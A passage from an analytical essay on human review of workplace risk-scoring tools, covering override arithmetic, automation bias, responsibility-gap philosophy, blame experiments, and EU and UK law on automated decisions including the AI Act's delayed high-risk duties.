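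Suppose a tool makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations and 100 of them are wrong. A reviewer who overrides 100 at random will, on average, correct 10 errors and create 90, raising the total from 100 to 180. A reviewer who overrides exactly the 100 wrong ones leaves no errors but has the same override rate of 10%.

| The reviewer's decisions | Errors corrected | Errors created | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
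| Overrides nothing | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Overrides 100 at random | 10 | 90 | 180 |
| Overrides 100, half of them wrong | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Overrides the 100 wrong ones | 100 | 0 | 0 |

A reviewer reduces the number of errors only if more than half of their overrides are right. With this tool, the reviewer must be more than five times as good as chance at finding its mistakes. If only 10 of the 1,000 recommendations were wrong, the reviewer would have to be more than 50 times as good as chance. A more accurate tool is therefore harder to improve on.

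Counting errors also treats them all as equally harmful. If wrongly taking an employee off duty does three times as much harm as wrongly leaving one on duty, a manager who lifts restrictions reduces harm overall when more than a quarter of those decisions are right. The usefulness of an override depends on what the tool recommends. If Chicago's police department suspended every officer its model flagged, a supervisor who refused every suspension would usually be right without checking the individual cases.

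An override rate also does not measure how many people the tool missed. A manager who receives only flagged cases can dismiss false alarms but is not prompted to look for missed cases. Most veterans who die by suicide are not on the REACH VET list, so even a perfect reviewer of the list would not see them.

An institution that wants to know whether its reviewers improve on the tool's recommendations must find out which recommendations were wrong. Later events don't always show this. If the manager takes the nurse off nights and she stays well, the change may have protected her or she may never have been in danger. A better test is to give a sample of flagged and unflagged files to experienced staff who cannot see the scores, and compare their conclusions with the managers' decisions. The institution could also insert practice cases with known errors and count how many the managers catch.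 The fault in Allegheny County accidentally provided such a test.

### What a decision-maker needs

The EDPS holds that human oversight is meaningful only if it is carefully structured to account for the system's limits and how people interact with it. In its view, oversight often fails because the institution set it up badly or because the person overseeing the system lacks control over it. The research points to several conditions an institution can check before telling staff that a manager will review their scores.

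The decision-maker needs information that did not come from the tool, and should ideally consider it before seeing the tool's output. Ziadeh and Knoche report that people rely more on AI when they see its recommendation before forming an opinion, and that forming one first can make their decisions more accurate. Green, who is sceptical of most remedies, also considers this one promising. The nurse's manager could talk to her about her sleep, her shifts and her life at home, then write down a provisional view before opening the score. This would not work where the flag is the only reason for the conversation, but the tool could then show the manager only whom to see, and withhold the score and its explanation until afterwards.

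If the hospital flags forty nurses and each case needs half an hour of conversation, the reviews will take twenty hours. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite studies in which time pressure and complex tasks made people rely more on automated advice. At Jobindex, the group of candidates that recruiters examined most closely was also the most evenly balanced between men and women. If a hospital adds the reviews to a full workload, its managers will probably approve most flags without reading them.

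The decision-maker must have the authority to change the result. Analysts under Chicago's draft directive lacked it because they could cancel only duplicate flags. Authority over the immediate decision may not be enough. If the manager leaves the nurse on nights but the flag stays in her file, the next manager may act on it.

Disagreeing with the tool must also be safe. If the manager ignores a flag and the nurse collapses, anyone can see that the manager had a warning. If the manager follows a false alarm, the nurse loses £144 a week and probably nobody records a mistake. A cautious manager will therefore follow the flag even when it seems wrong. The hospital can reduce this pressure by judging the manager on the reasons available at the time, and by counting unnecessary restrictions as errors too.

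Training helps less than institutions tend to assume. According to Green, automation bias persists even after people are trained and explicitly told to verify a system. General warnings may do little, since the professionals in the Commission's experiment received one and still did not rate the discriminatory AI as less fair. Teaching managers about the particular tool is probably more useful, including which events it predicts, how often its flags are false alarms and which facts it cannot take into account. Managers also need to learn later how their decisions turned out, as the Commission's interviewees requested.

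A decision-maker may favour advice that confirms an existing opinion. Gaudeul and colleagues cite research in which police officers followed AI recommendations that matched their professional intuition and disregarded those that did not. A supervisor who already considers an officer a troublemaker is thus unlikely to question a flag that supports that view. A second reviewer who does not know the officer would have less reason to accept the flag.

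### Whether expecting to justify a decision helps

People might check a tool more carefully if they knew they would have to explain their decision. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite an experiment in which such social accountability reduced automation bias. The experiment comes from research on automated cockpits, where pilots can catch the computer's errors by checking an instrument. A supervisor has no such instrument for checking a burnout score, so the effect may be smaller.

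People may also feel less responsible when they follow a machine. Gaudeul and colleagues describe a study which found that decision-makers do not necessarily feel guilty about following a biased algorithm. The researchers explained this by comparing the algorithm to an authority whose orders a person obeys. Requiring decision-makers to explain their decisions might make them feel more responsible, but only if "the tool recommended it" does not count as an explanation.

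Many institutions ask for reasons only when someone departs from the tool's advice. Allegheny County required a supervisor's approval for some decisions not to investigate, and Green reports that other agencies require written reasons for overrides. He lists both among the measures researchers still need to evaluate. Asking for reasons only for overrides makes agreement easier, because a busy manager can follow the flag with one click but must write a paragraph to reject it. This may suit child protection, where a wrong decision not to investigate can lead to a child's death, but it suits adverse decisions about staff much less well, because the person the tool has flagged is the one who needs protection.

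An employer could instead require reasons for every decision that changes someone's duties or pay, whether or not it follows the tool. The teams in Grimon and Mills's trial did something similar when they discussed each family together and wrote down the main points, but the trial did not test the effect of the notes separately. The reasons should include at least one fact that the decision-maker did not get from the tool. For example, "She told me she has not slept properly since March and asked to come off nights" would be acceptable because it includes facts the nurse could confirm or deny, whereas "Flagged as high risk" only repeats the tool's output.

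## Who is morally responsible for the decision

Written reasons give others something to question, but they do not settle whether the manager deserves blame if the decision harms the nurse. Some philosophers think that when a machine has learned its own rules, perhaps nobody deserves blame for the harm, because the people involved no longer know enough about the machine or have enough control over it. If this is true of tools that produce burnout scores and misconduct flags, the people who each said the decision was not theirs have a sound excuse.

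### The responsibility-gap argument

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), gave the problem its name. His argument has three steps:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they know the relevant facts and have enough control over what happens.
2. Neither the makers nor the users of a learning machine can fully predict or control what it does.
3. Therefore, when such a machine causes harm that nobody could foresee or prevent, nobody is responsible for that harm.

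The maker of an ordinary machine passes control to the user through the operating instructions. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible because everyone knows how a candle behaves, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. Learning machines disrupt this arrangement. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights that nobody can interpret directly, so its makers can only test it and observe the results. If it continues to learn in use, its behaviour also depends on what happens after they release it.

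Matthias imagines a lift that learns an office tower's traffic by trial and error. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and errors are unavoidable in a system that learns this way.

Some accidents are already nobody's fault. If a technician on Earth loses a Mars rover in a sandstorm because radio signals take twenty minutes to arrive, society bears the cost and blames no one. Matthias expects learning machines to make such cases more common. He thinks giving up the machines is unrealistic and blaming people for what they could not control is unjust.

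### Testing the argument on a tool that only advises

A burnout score affects a nurse only when somebody acts on it, whereas a lift moves its passengers directly. The nurse's manager changed the rota and could have decided not to. The second step of the argument therefore seems to fail for advisory tools, because a person controls the act that does the harm.

Matthias considers a similar answer and rejects it. One of his examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. An expert could confirm each diagnosis, but the program is meant for places that have no expert, and Matthias writes that nobody would need such machines if every one of them could have an expert.

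Evidence on human review suggests that many hospital ward managers would miss an error in a burnout score, but they still control the decision. A manager can find out whether day shifts would help a nurse without knowing whether her score is right.

The first step depends on how much a person has to know. Matthias sets a high standard. He argues that even if 97% of lifts run almost perfectly, that statistic does not rule out an error, so it cannot help settle who is responsible. This is plausible for a lift, since nobody can use the statistic to prevent a particular delay. It is much less plausible for a risk score. A Chicago commander who knows that about nine in ten flags are false alarms cannot tell which ones are false, but knows enough not to suspend an officer because of a flag alone.

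Dennis Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, offers a better standard for organisations. Executives are responsible for a subordinate's mistake if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, even if they did not foresee that particular one.

Some welfare tools are also easier to inspect than the machines Matthias describes. Developers can read the weights in the Army's suicide model, and a model of that kind changes only when somebody retrains it. The Chicago misconduct model is much harder to follow.

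The argument is stronger for people the tool does not flag, because no manager makes a decision about them. Somebody chose the length of the list, but that person never considered the individual who died. The argument also has some force when a language model's summary omits a hospital appointment and the supervisor has neither a reason to expect the omission nor time to read the file.

### Choosing to rely on a tool nobody can check

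One reply to Matthias is that people can be responsible for relying on a machine even if they cannot predict what it will do. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) gives the example of a trained military commander who knowingly deploys an unpredictable system, which then unlawfully kills civilians. The commander could not foresee those deaths, but could have foreseen the danger and chose to accept it. Similarly, a hospital director who buys a burnout assessment tool without asking how often it is wrong has chosen to act in ignorance.

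This reply works less well for a junior manager. Suppose the hospital tells its ward managers to act on every flag within two days. The managers did not choose the tool, have never seen its error rate and would risk a reprimand if they ignored a flag. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci recognise a similar problem among soldiers who know the law but cannot use a new weapon lawfully because they lack the training or the capacity to resist pressure from superiors.

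People can feel pressure to follow a tool's recommendation even when no one orders them to. In *The Challenges of Algorithm-Based HR Decision-Making for Personal Integrity*, Leicht-Deobald, Busch and colleagues (2019) argue that an algorithm's apparent objectivity makes it hard for a human-resources manager to hire anyone other than the applicant it suggests. They fear that managers will come to follow procedures instead of acting on their own convictions.

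The junior manager should not have to answer for the hospital's decision to use the tool, but that does not excuse everything the manager did with it. Thompson points out that when officials say "I had no choice", they usually mean that they did not choose the options in front of them. He would judge them on the options they realistically had. This manager could have asked the nurse about money, offered her fewer nights instead of none, or recorded a disagreement with the flag. If two days left no time for any of that, the person who set the deadline should answer for it. An order to rely on a tool moves responsibility to the person who gave the order.

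### The problem of many hands

It can be hard to identify who is morally responsible for a decision. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), Thompson called this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is difficult to hold any of them morally responsible. Nissenbaum later listed this problem as a barrier to accountability, along with the use of computers as scapegoats. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note that bureaucracies and companies can create such gaps in responsibility even without machine learning.

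Software involves more companies in a decision, and the parts they make can interact badly. In *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) studied tools that screen job applicants. A program that extracts facts from CVs may be unbiased by itself but contribute to discrimination when an employer combines it with a certain ranking algorithm and cutoff. Each company may believe that it has complied with the rules. Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that no single company can see enough to audit the whole system, even if all of them cooperate.

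Thompson nevertheless thinks that institutions give up on individual responsibility too soon. He accepts that ignorance and compulsion can excuse people, but not if the ignorance was deliberate or negligent. He also rejects the excuse that any other manager would have done the same, because every manager could say so, and then nobody would be responsible.

He also recommends describing the harm precisely, because responsibility for "the effect of the burnout programme on staff" is harder to assign than responsibility for writing a procedure that did not require managers to check how a shift change would affect pay.

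Individual faults may seem too small for the harm they cause together. If a tool wrongly moves 200 nurses off nights, perhaps nobody did anything worse than skip a check. Thompson proposes giving named people the job of monitoring how the organisation works and correcting its defects. If they neglect that job and harm happens again, others will know whom to blame.

He says these overseers must be independent and knowledgeable, but concedes that the two requirements conflict. The people who know most about a hospital's rota system probably work with those who run it. He also acknowledges the irony of answering the problem of many hands with more hands, though these have clearly defined duties.

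### The moral crumple zone

Without such duties, blame tends to fall on whoever was closest to the harm. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares that person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. A human operator with little control over an automated system can take the blame, which protects the technology's reputation and draws attention away from the people who designed and managed it.

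One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in one crucial tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks the *Los Angeles Times* blamed "human error" in a headline. But plant managers had known for weeks about the blocked pipe that started the trouble, and had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

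Elish does not deny that the operators made the accident worse, but she argues that an inquiry that examines only their actions overlooks the people who decided what they could see and do. A hospital could make the same mistake. Suppose its screen shows managers a nurse's risk tier but not her night premium. When she complains, the hospital reprimands her manager for not asking about pay and leaves the screen unchanged. The reprimand may be fair, but the next manager still will not see the premium.

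The comparison can also make managers seem less responsible than they are. The operators had to interpret many alarms at once at four in the morning, whereas a ward manager usually has time to speak to the nurse. A manager becomes a moral crumple zone only if the hospital withholds the time, information or authority needed to make a good decision and then blames the manager for the result.

### Four gaps and meaningful human control

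Matthias's argument concerns blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think automation can weaken other kinds of responsibility too, and they distinguish four gaps. The table applies them to the nurse.

| Gap | What is missing | How it could arise for the nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for the harm | Everyone who contributed has a reasonable excuse |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their reasons to one another | Her manager cannot tell her why her score was high |
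| Public accountability | A public body's ability to explain its decisions to a forum | The hospital refers an inspector to the vendor, who keeps the model secret |
| Active responsibility | The awareness, ability or motivation to prevent harm in advance | Nobody thinks it is their job to check the effect on her pay |

Closing one gap can leave the others open. A clear explanation of the score would help the manager talk to the nurse, but it would not make anybody check her pay. She could also be compensated without learning why it happened.

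Some philosophers consider a culpability gap acceptable. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, as described by Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, compare AI to bridges, which occasionally collapse although nobody was at fault. On this view, society can tolerate such failures if engineers have made them as rare as the technology allows and minimised the risk to each person. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this leaves engineers to decide how much risk is reasonable. Their reply is convincing for welfare tools, because VA's choice of how many veterans to flag depended heavily on how many calls its staff could make, and engineers have no special authority over that.

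Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's own remedy is "meaningful human control", which Santoni de Sio developed with Jeroen van den Hoven in 2018. It sets two conditions for the whole system, including the people and procedures around the software:

- Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and to the relevant facts.
- Tracing requires that, for each relevant action of the system, at least one person in its design or use understands what the system can and cannot do. The same person must also know that others may rightly hold them responsible for it, and be able to fulfil that role.

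The software need not understand anyone's reasons, because a person can take them into account. For example, a nurse may work nights to avoid paying for childcare. The overall system tracks that reason if her manager asks about it and can change the decision, but not if every nurse the software flags is moved to day shifts whatever she says.

Tracing responsibility for the decision fails if the vendor knows the tool's error rate but not that a flag can change a rota, while the manager knows the effect on the rota but not the error rate. The hospital could train the manager, or give the decision to an occupational-health doctor who understands both.

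The two conditions are useful for finding faults before anyone is hurt. But the hospital's wishes to fill its night shifts and to avoid paying for sick leave are also reasons. Tracking does not determine which reasons should prevail when these conflict with the nurse's, so somebody has to make that choice and defend it.

### Three ways to assign responsibility

An institution could hold the manager who makes the decision fully responsible, as if the tool were a reference book. This gives managers a strong reason to check the tool, and gives the employee affected someone to question. The best objection is that it blames managers for errors they could not have detected. It also gives senior officials less reason to buy a better tool, since managers will take the blame for a bad one.

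A second approach is to divide responsibility in proportion to control. This seems fairer, because a vendor who hid a known defect would answer for more than a manager who trusted the product. But control does not divide into shares that add up to 100%. Either the official who set the threshold or the nurse's manager could have prevented her loss. Each might deserve full blame for what they did, and neither is less to blame because the other was also careless.

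Proportional shares would also be a poor basis for repaying the nurse. Suppose an assessor attributes 40% of the harm to the manager, 30% to the official and 30% to the vendor. It is hard to see what measurement could support those figures. If the nurse could not make the vendor pay its share, she would go without about £43 of her weekly £144.

Under a third approach, the institution answers for the outcome regardless of what its staff did. The nurse then doesn't have to find out who made the mistake, and the hospital has the money to repay her and the power to change the procedure. Philosophers dispute whether an organisation can be a moral agent, but Thompson points out that society can fine or condemn one either way.

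Thompson objects to holding only the organisation responsible, because then its members are either all to blame or all excused. He criticises the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 for choosing not to assign individual blame. One of its chairs later said that a list of "bad actors" would have destroyed the commission. The decision may have kept the commission together, but Thompson argues that a report that leaves out individual responsibility is an inadequate guide for future officials.

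These objections favour the combined arrangement, in which the hospital is accountable to the nurse and its staff are accountable within the hospital. The hospital should restore her shifts and pay before finding out who was at fault. If a defective tool misled a manager who had asked sensible questions, the manager deserves no blame, but the hospital still owes the nurse a remedy. Legal liability may differ from moral responsibility.

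### Whom people blame

People do not necessarily blame the machine. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 1,801 participants in total. Participants read about a two-member bank team that had made a mistake in processing loans, such as discriminating against applicants. The team was either two people or a person and an AI system, and the description gave no reason to think that either member was more at fault.

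Participants assigned the human 7 to 14 points more responsibility, on a 100-point scale, when the human's partner was an AI rather than another person. They did so even when they imagined themselves as the human. In one experiment, they gave themselves 55.6 points with an AI partner and 45.3 with a human one. Participants saw the AI as less autonomous, which statistically accounted for the effect. They may have reasoned that it could work only within limits that other people had set.

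The result fits Elish's concern that people blame the nearest person, but it does not show that the participants were wrong, because a human colleague often does have more freedom to act. The scenarios were also imaginary, the researchers did not register their plans in advance, and they cite earlier studies in which people readily blamed algorithms.

In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy tested whether an official can use an algorithm's advice to avoid blame. Their scenario involved a judge rather than an employer. The judge gives probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then kills a pedestrian. Some participants read that the judge had followed an algorithm's recommendation of probation, and others read that the judge had overruled its recommendation of prison.

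In the first experiment, with 2,765 Americans, participants blamed the judge about 9% more for agreeing with the algorithm than for deciding alone, and about 6% more for overruling it. They also blamed the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but this did not reduce the blame they gave the judge. These effects were small, and a second experiment found no significant difference in blame between a judge who had the algorithm's advice and one who did not. Some participants thought that a judge who agreed with the algorithm had failed to exercise judgement, and blamed the judge more.

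Officials may nevertheless expect the advice to protect them. Ozer and colleagues cite a study of Kentucky bail decisions in which a lenient recommendation made a lenient decision about 50% more likely in borderline cases. Its author suggests that judges expected less blame for a wrong decision if they had followed the recommendation. Ozer and colleagues also mention a school therapist who said he would be unlikely to contradict an AI system that flagged a student as potentially suicidal, because he might be liable.

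A manager also has to satisfy superiors, who may judge an override more harshly than the public does. *Workers are being punished for ignoring AI advice*, from theHRDIRECTOR, reports a laboratory experiment in which decision-makers could follow an AI recommendation or use their own judgement, and managers then set their bonuses. The managers paid less to those who rejected the advice, even when doing so produced a better result. An institution that rewards agreement like this discourages staff from correcting the tool, so it has little reason to blame them later for following it.

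### Whether delegating to a machine loosens conduct

People may also behave worse when a machine does the objectionable part for them. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) describes tasks in which participants could profit by cheating. In one, they reported the results of die rolls, either personally or through a machine.

The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* describes three ways of instructing the machine. Some participants told it what to report for each die roll. Some chose whether to train it on records from an honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest player. Others set its goal on a seven-point scale from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

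According to Scientific American, only about 5% of participants were dishonest when they reported die rolls themselves. The figure rose to 88% when they delegated the reporting to a machine by giving it a goal. *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour* reports that requests for cheating increased when participants could get the machine to cheat without telling it to, whether delegation was optional or required.

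These results apply more directly to the officials who decide what a tool should do than to a manager who reads a burnout score, because the manager is receiving advice rather than delegating a task. An executive might be ashamed to write "put staff who take long sick leave at the top of the redundancy list", yet ask a vendor for a score that "minimises the cost of absence", even though the two instructions could select many of the same people. Dismissing someone who is ill is far more serious than misreporting a die roll, and executives may take more care when the stakes are higher. Still, an institution should make officials sign a plain statement of what a tool will do to people in foreseeable cases.

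### Who could have prevented each error

The person best able to prevent an error should be the first held responsible for it, but if that person lacked the means to prevent it, responsibility should pass to someone else. In hiring, Sharma and Molamohammadi find that vendors design the algorithms but see little of how employers use them, while employers choose and configure the tools but cannot inspect them. Auditors often have limited access to both the systems and the data. Whoever withholds information should therefore answer for the errors it would have prevented.

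An appeal reviewer cannot prevent the original error, but should answer for leaving it uncorrected. The table assigns responsibility for five common errors on this basis. If more than one error contributes to the same harm, each person answers for their own part.

| Error | Who could have prevented it | What they should have done | When someone else should answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad data | Data owner | Checked the records and corrected mistakes that staff reported | The institution gave staff no way to see or dispute their records |
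| Poor model | Vendor | Tested it on similar staff and disclosed its error rates and known omissions | The institution used it for a purpose the vendor had warned against |
| Wrong threshold | Official who sets the threshold | Weighed false alarms against missed cases, given what happens after a flag | Those who set the budget left too few staff for a suitable threshold |
| Unchecked flag | Decision-maker | Spoke to the person and looked for facts the tool lacked | The institution withheld the time, information or authority to disagree |
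| No follow-up | Decision-maker assigned to the case | Made sure that help arrived and checked whether it worked | A senior official assigned nobody, or moved the necessary staff to other work |

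## What the law requires of institutions and vendors

A vendor that hid a defect or an official who carelessly set a threshold may deserve blame without having broken any law. Legislators have mostly regulated the institutions that use these tools and, more recently, the vendors that supply them. The duties of institutions and vendors depend on the country, how much a human contributed to the decision and, in several places, whether the employee is a soldier.

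### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An institution may make such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents.

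This seems to exempt any tool that only advises a manager. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) narrowed the exemption in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. The case concerned a borrower, not an employee. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a lender negative information about a woman, and the lender refused her a loan. When she asked how SCHUFA had scored her, it told her the score and outlined the method but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the decisions.

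Article 22 applies if there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect. The Court found that SCHUFA's scoring met all three conditions. The word "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a probability about someone, and SCHUFA did this automatically. The effect was significant because, according to the referring German court, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. Producing a score is therefore an automated decision in itself if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

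The Court reasoned that otherwise nobody would have to explain the score. SCHUFA could say it had made no decision, and the bank would not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. Boardman writes in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duty to comply now falls on the agency as well as the lender. The Court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which an institution can break even if the person affected never invokes it.

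### Whether the nurse's score is a decision

The nurse works in Britain, where different rules now apply. At a hospital in Dublin, her burnout score would be a decision in the Court's sense if it largely determined what happened to her. The German court looked at what banks usually did, so one manager's choice would not settle this. The Court did not set a percentage, but if the tool flagged 40 nurses and managers changed the rotas of 38, the score would play much the same role as SCHUFA's. If managers spoke to all 40 and changed only 15 rotas, it would be hard to say that the score had determined the outcome.

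Article 22 also requires the effect on her to be significant. Losing a sixth of her pay probably qualifies, but an offer of counselling that she could refuse probably does not. Whether Article 22 covers the same score could therefore vary between wards, depending on how each ward uses it.

SCHUFA was a separate company that decided for itself how to use people's data, which made it a "controller" under the GDPR. Many vendors of workplace tools process staff data only on the employer's instructions. In that case, the hospital is the controller for both the score and the rota, and it would have to comply with Article 22. The ruling does not automatically make the vendor answerable to the nurse.

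A hospital that came under Article 22 would struggle to qualify for an exception. An estimate of someone's burnout is very likely health data, which the article allows in the decisions it covers only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. Consent is a weak basis at work, because an employee may be afraid to refuse.

The hospital also cannot avoid the rule by having a manager approve every flag. Adams-Prassl (2025), in *Should we ban automated decisions?*, quotes guidance from European data protection authorities that an institution cannot escape Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result, and should consider all the relevant data.

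Adams-Prassl, an Oxford law professor, doubts that the general ban works. National authorities and courts disagree about when a decision is solely automated, and he thinks the SCHUFA ruling added to the confusion. He would prefer to ban the automation of particular decisions, such as dismissal. For other decisions, he would rely on consulting people beforehand, reviewing individual cases afterwards and regularly checking the system's overall effects. The EU has taken this approach for people who work through digital platforms, such as delivery riders. Under its Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, only a human may suspend or terminate a worker's account or make an equally harmful decision.

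His proposal fits the evidence that human reviewers often fail to correct a tool's errors. But the nurse kept her job and lost £144 a week, so a ban limited to dismissals would not help her.

Parts of the GDPR protect employees even when a manager makes the decision rather than deferring to an automated tool. Under Article 5, an institution must collect personal data for specified purposes, must not reuse it for incompatible ones, and must keep it accurate and limited to what is necessary. It must also be able to show that it has complied. A hospital that surveyed its nurses to offer them counselling would find it hard to justify using their answers to select people for redundancy.

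Article 22 may become weaker. Social Europe's *The Digital Omnibus* describes a proposal under which an employer could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision instead, and warns that employers could then present automated rating or discipline as a contractual necessity.

### What the AI Act will require

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates tools that inform human decisions as well as those that replace them. It places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. According to the law firm Ogletree, these include AI for decisions on employment terms, promotion and dismissal, for allocating tasks based on behaviour or personal traits, and for monitoring or evaluating workers.

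A vendor can normally argue that a listed system is not high-risk because it performs only a narrow or preparatory task. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows that vendors cannot make this argument for systems that profile people. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate someone, for instance by predicting their health, reliability or performance at work, and most tools that flag individual staff do this.

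The tool must still be on the list, which depends on its intended purpose as stated in the vendor's instructions and sales material. A misconduct model like Chicago's would clearly qualify because it evaluates officers' behaviour. A burnout tool sold for planning individual nurses' shifts would probably qualify too. If the vendor sold the same tool only to help occupational-health staff offer counselling, it could argue that the tool informs no employment decision. A hospital that then used the tool to change people's shifts could legally become the provider under Article 25 and take on the vendor's duties as well as its own. A simple formula that counts overtime would generally be outside the Act, which covers systems that infer how to produce their output, but the GDPR would still apply.

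The table sets out the duties that matter most for a high-risk burnout tool.

| Article | Who bears the duty | What they would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Vendor | State the tool's purpose, tested accuracy and known risks and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups |
| 14 | Vendor | Design the tool so that managers can understand its limits, interpret a score, override it and stay aware of automation bias |
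| 26(2) | Employer | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
| 26(4) and (5) | Employer | Use relevant and representative data where it controls the data, monitor the tool, and suspend it if it presents a risk |
| 26(7) and (11) | Employer | Tell staff and their representatives before using the tool, and tell people when it helps make decisions about them |
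| 27 | Public bodies and private providers of public services | Assess beforehand who could be harmed, how people will oversee the tool and how those affected can complain |

A hospital that met all these duties could still treat the nurse badly. The vendor must disclose accuracy figures but has some choice over which ones, so it might report an AUC of 0.83 and leave out precision, the figure her manager most needs. The hospital must choose a competent overseer, but the Act neither requires that person to speak to the nurse before changing her rota nor sets a minimum time for each case. Article 14 relies largely on overseers being aware of automation bias, although a warning did little to help the professionals in the European Commission's experiment.

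Some vendors may also be unable to supply the information. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) examined recruitment tools built on another company's general-purpose language model. The vendor must show that the finished tool complies with the Act, but may depend on the model's developer for the technical evidence. If the developer withholds that evidence, the employer may find it hard to oversee the tool. A vendor whose product summarises employees' files would have the same difficulty.

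### Why these duties start in December 2027

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, and moved the date for employment tools to 2 December 2027.

*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* reproduces the legislators' reasons. The technical standards that vendors would use to show compliance were late, and member states were late in designating the national authorities that would enforce the rules. These delays made compliance more expensive than expected. ActuIA's *HR Tools and Artificial Intelligence* reports that only eight of the 27 member states had designated their authorities by March 2026. According to Euronews (2025), the Commission also said that companies needed time to adapt.

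Missing technical standards are a good reason to give vendors more time to test and document their products, but not to postpone the employer's duty to tell workers about a tool, because a hospital can inform its staff without such standards. In *AI at work* (2026), the German employers' confederation (BDA) had asked for that duty to be revised. The amended Act keeps it, but employers do not yet have to comply.

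Tools already in use may be exempt from the high-risk duties for longer. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the duties will apply to a system placed on the market before 2 December 2027 only if it is substantially modified afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption covers the type and model, so a vendor can keep selling an unchanged product to new customers. A private clinic that buys an existing burnout tool in 2028 might therefore never have to meet the duties, while a public hospital using the same tool would have until 2030.

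The delay matters most for tools that inform a real human decision. ActuIA points out that a score falls outside Article 22 if it goes to a committee with effective discretion, but the AI Act would have regulated it from August 2026. The nurse's tool is in this position if her manager actually weighed the flag.

Trade unions objected to the package from the start. The European Trade Union Confederation complained in *Commission must respect EU rule-making rather than bowing to Silicon Valley* that the package would delay and weaken the rules on high-risk AI, including in workplaces. Its deputy general secretary, Isabelle Schömann, told industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial unions, that the Act had done little for workers to begin with and that the EU needed a separate law on AI at work. The unions also opposed a change to the duty to train staff. Employers previously had to ensure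 that staff who use AI understood it well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding.

As the negotiations ended, the unions concentrated on physical safety. industriAll Europe's *Urgent concerns regarding the Digital AI Omnibus* (2026) opposed removing machinery from the Act's direct requirements and narrowing the definition of safety components. Neither change affects burnout scores, but the principle behind the objection applies to them. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* argues that responsibility for new risks must stay with those who design, make and deploy a technology, and should not pass to the workers who operate it. Those workers include ward managers who have to act on flags that nobody has explained.

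Member states may protect workers further, and some already do. In Germany, for example, an employer needs the agreement of its works council, which staff elect to represent them, before introducing technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance. The EU's ban on inferring emotions at work also remains in force.

### The United Kingdom after the 2025 Act

British law has become more permissive about automated decisions. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the UK version of Article 22 with four new articles, fully in force since 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes this as a move from generally prohibiting automated decisions, with narrow exceptions, to permitting them with safeguards. The new rules are not retroactive, so the old ones apply if the nurse's hospital changed her rota in January 2026.

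An employer may now leave a significant decision to software if the employer informs the person and enables them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far profiling led to the decision. The Act leaves much of the meaning open, but with Parliament's approval ministers can make regulations that define which kinds of involvement count.

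LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a guide from London's public-sector technology office and a law firm, says review must be timely, meaningful and competent. By that standard, the nurse's manager was meaningfully involved if the manager considered her circumstances and could have left her on nights. The new safeguards would not apply in that case, but the hospital would still have to use her data lawfully and fairly.

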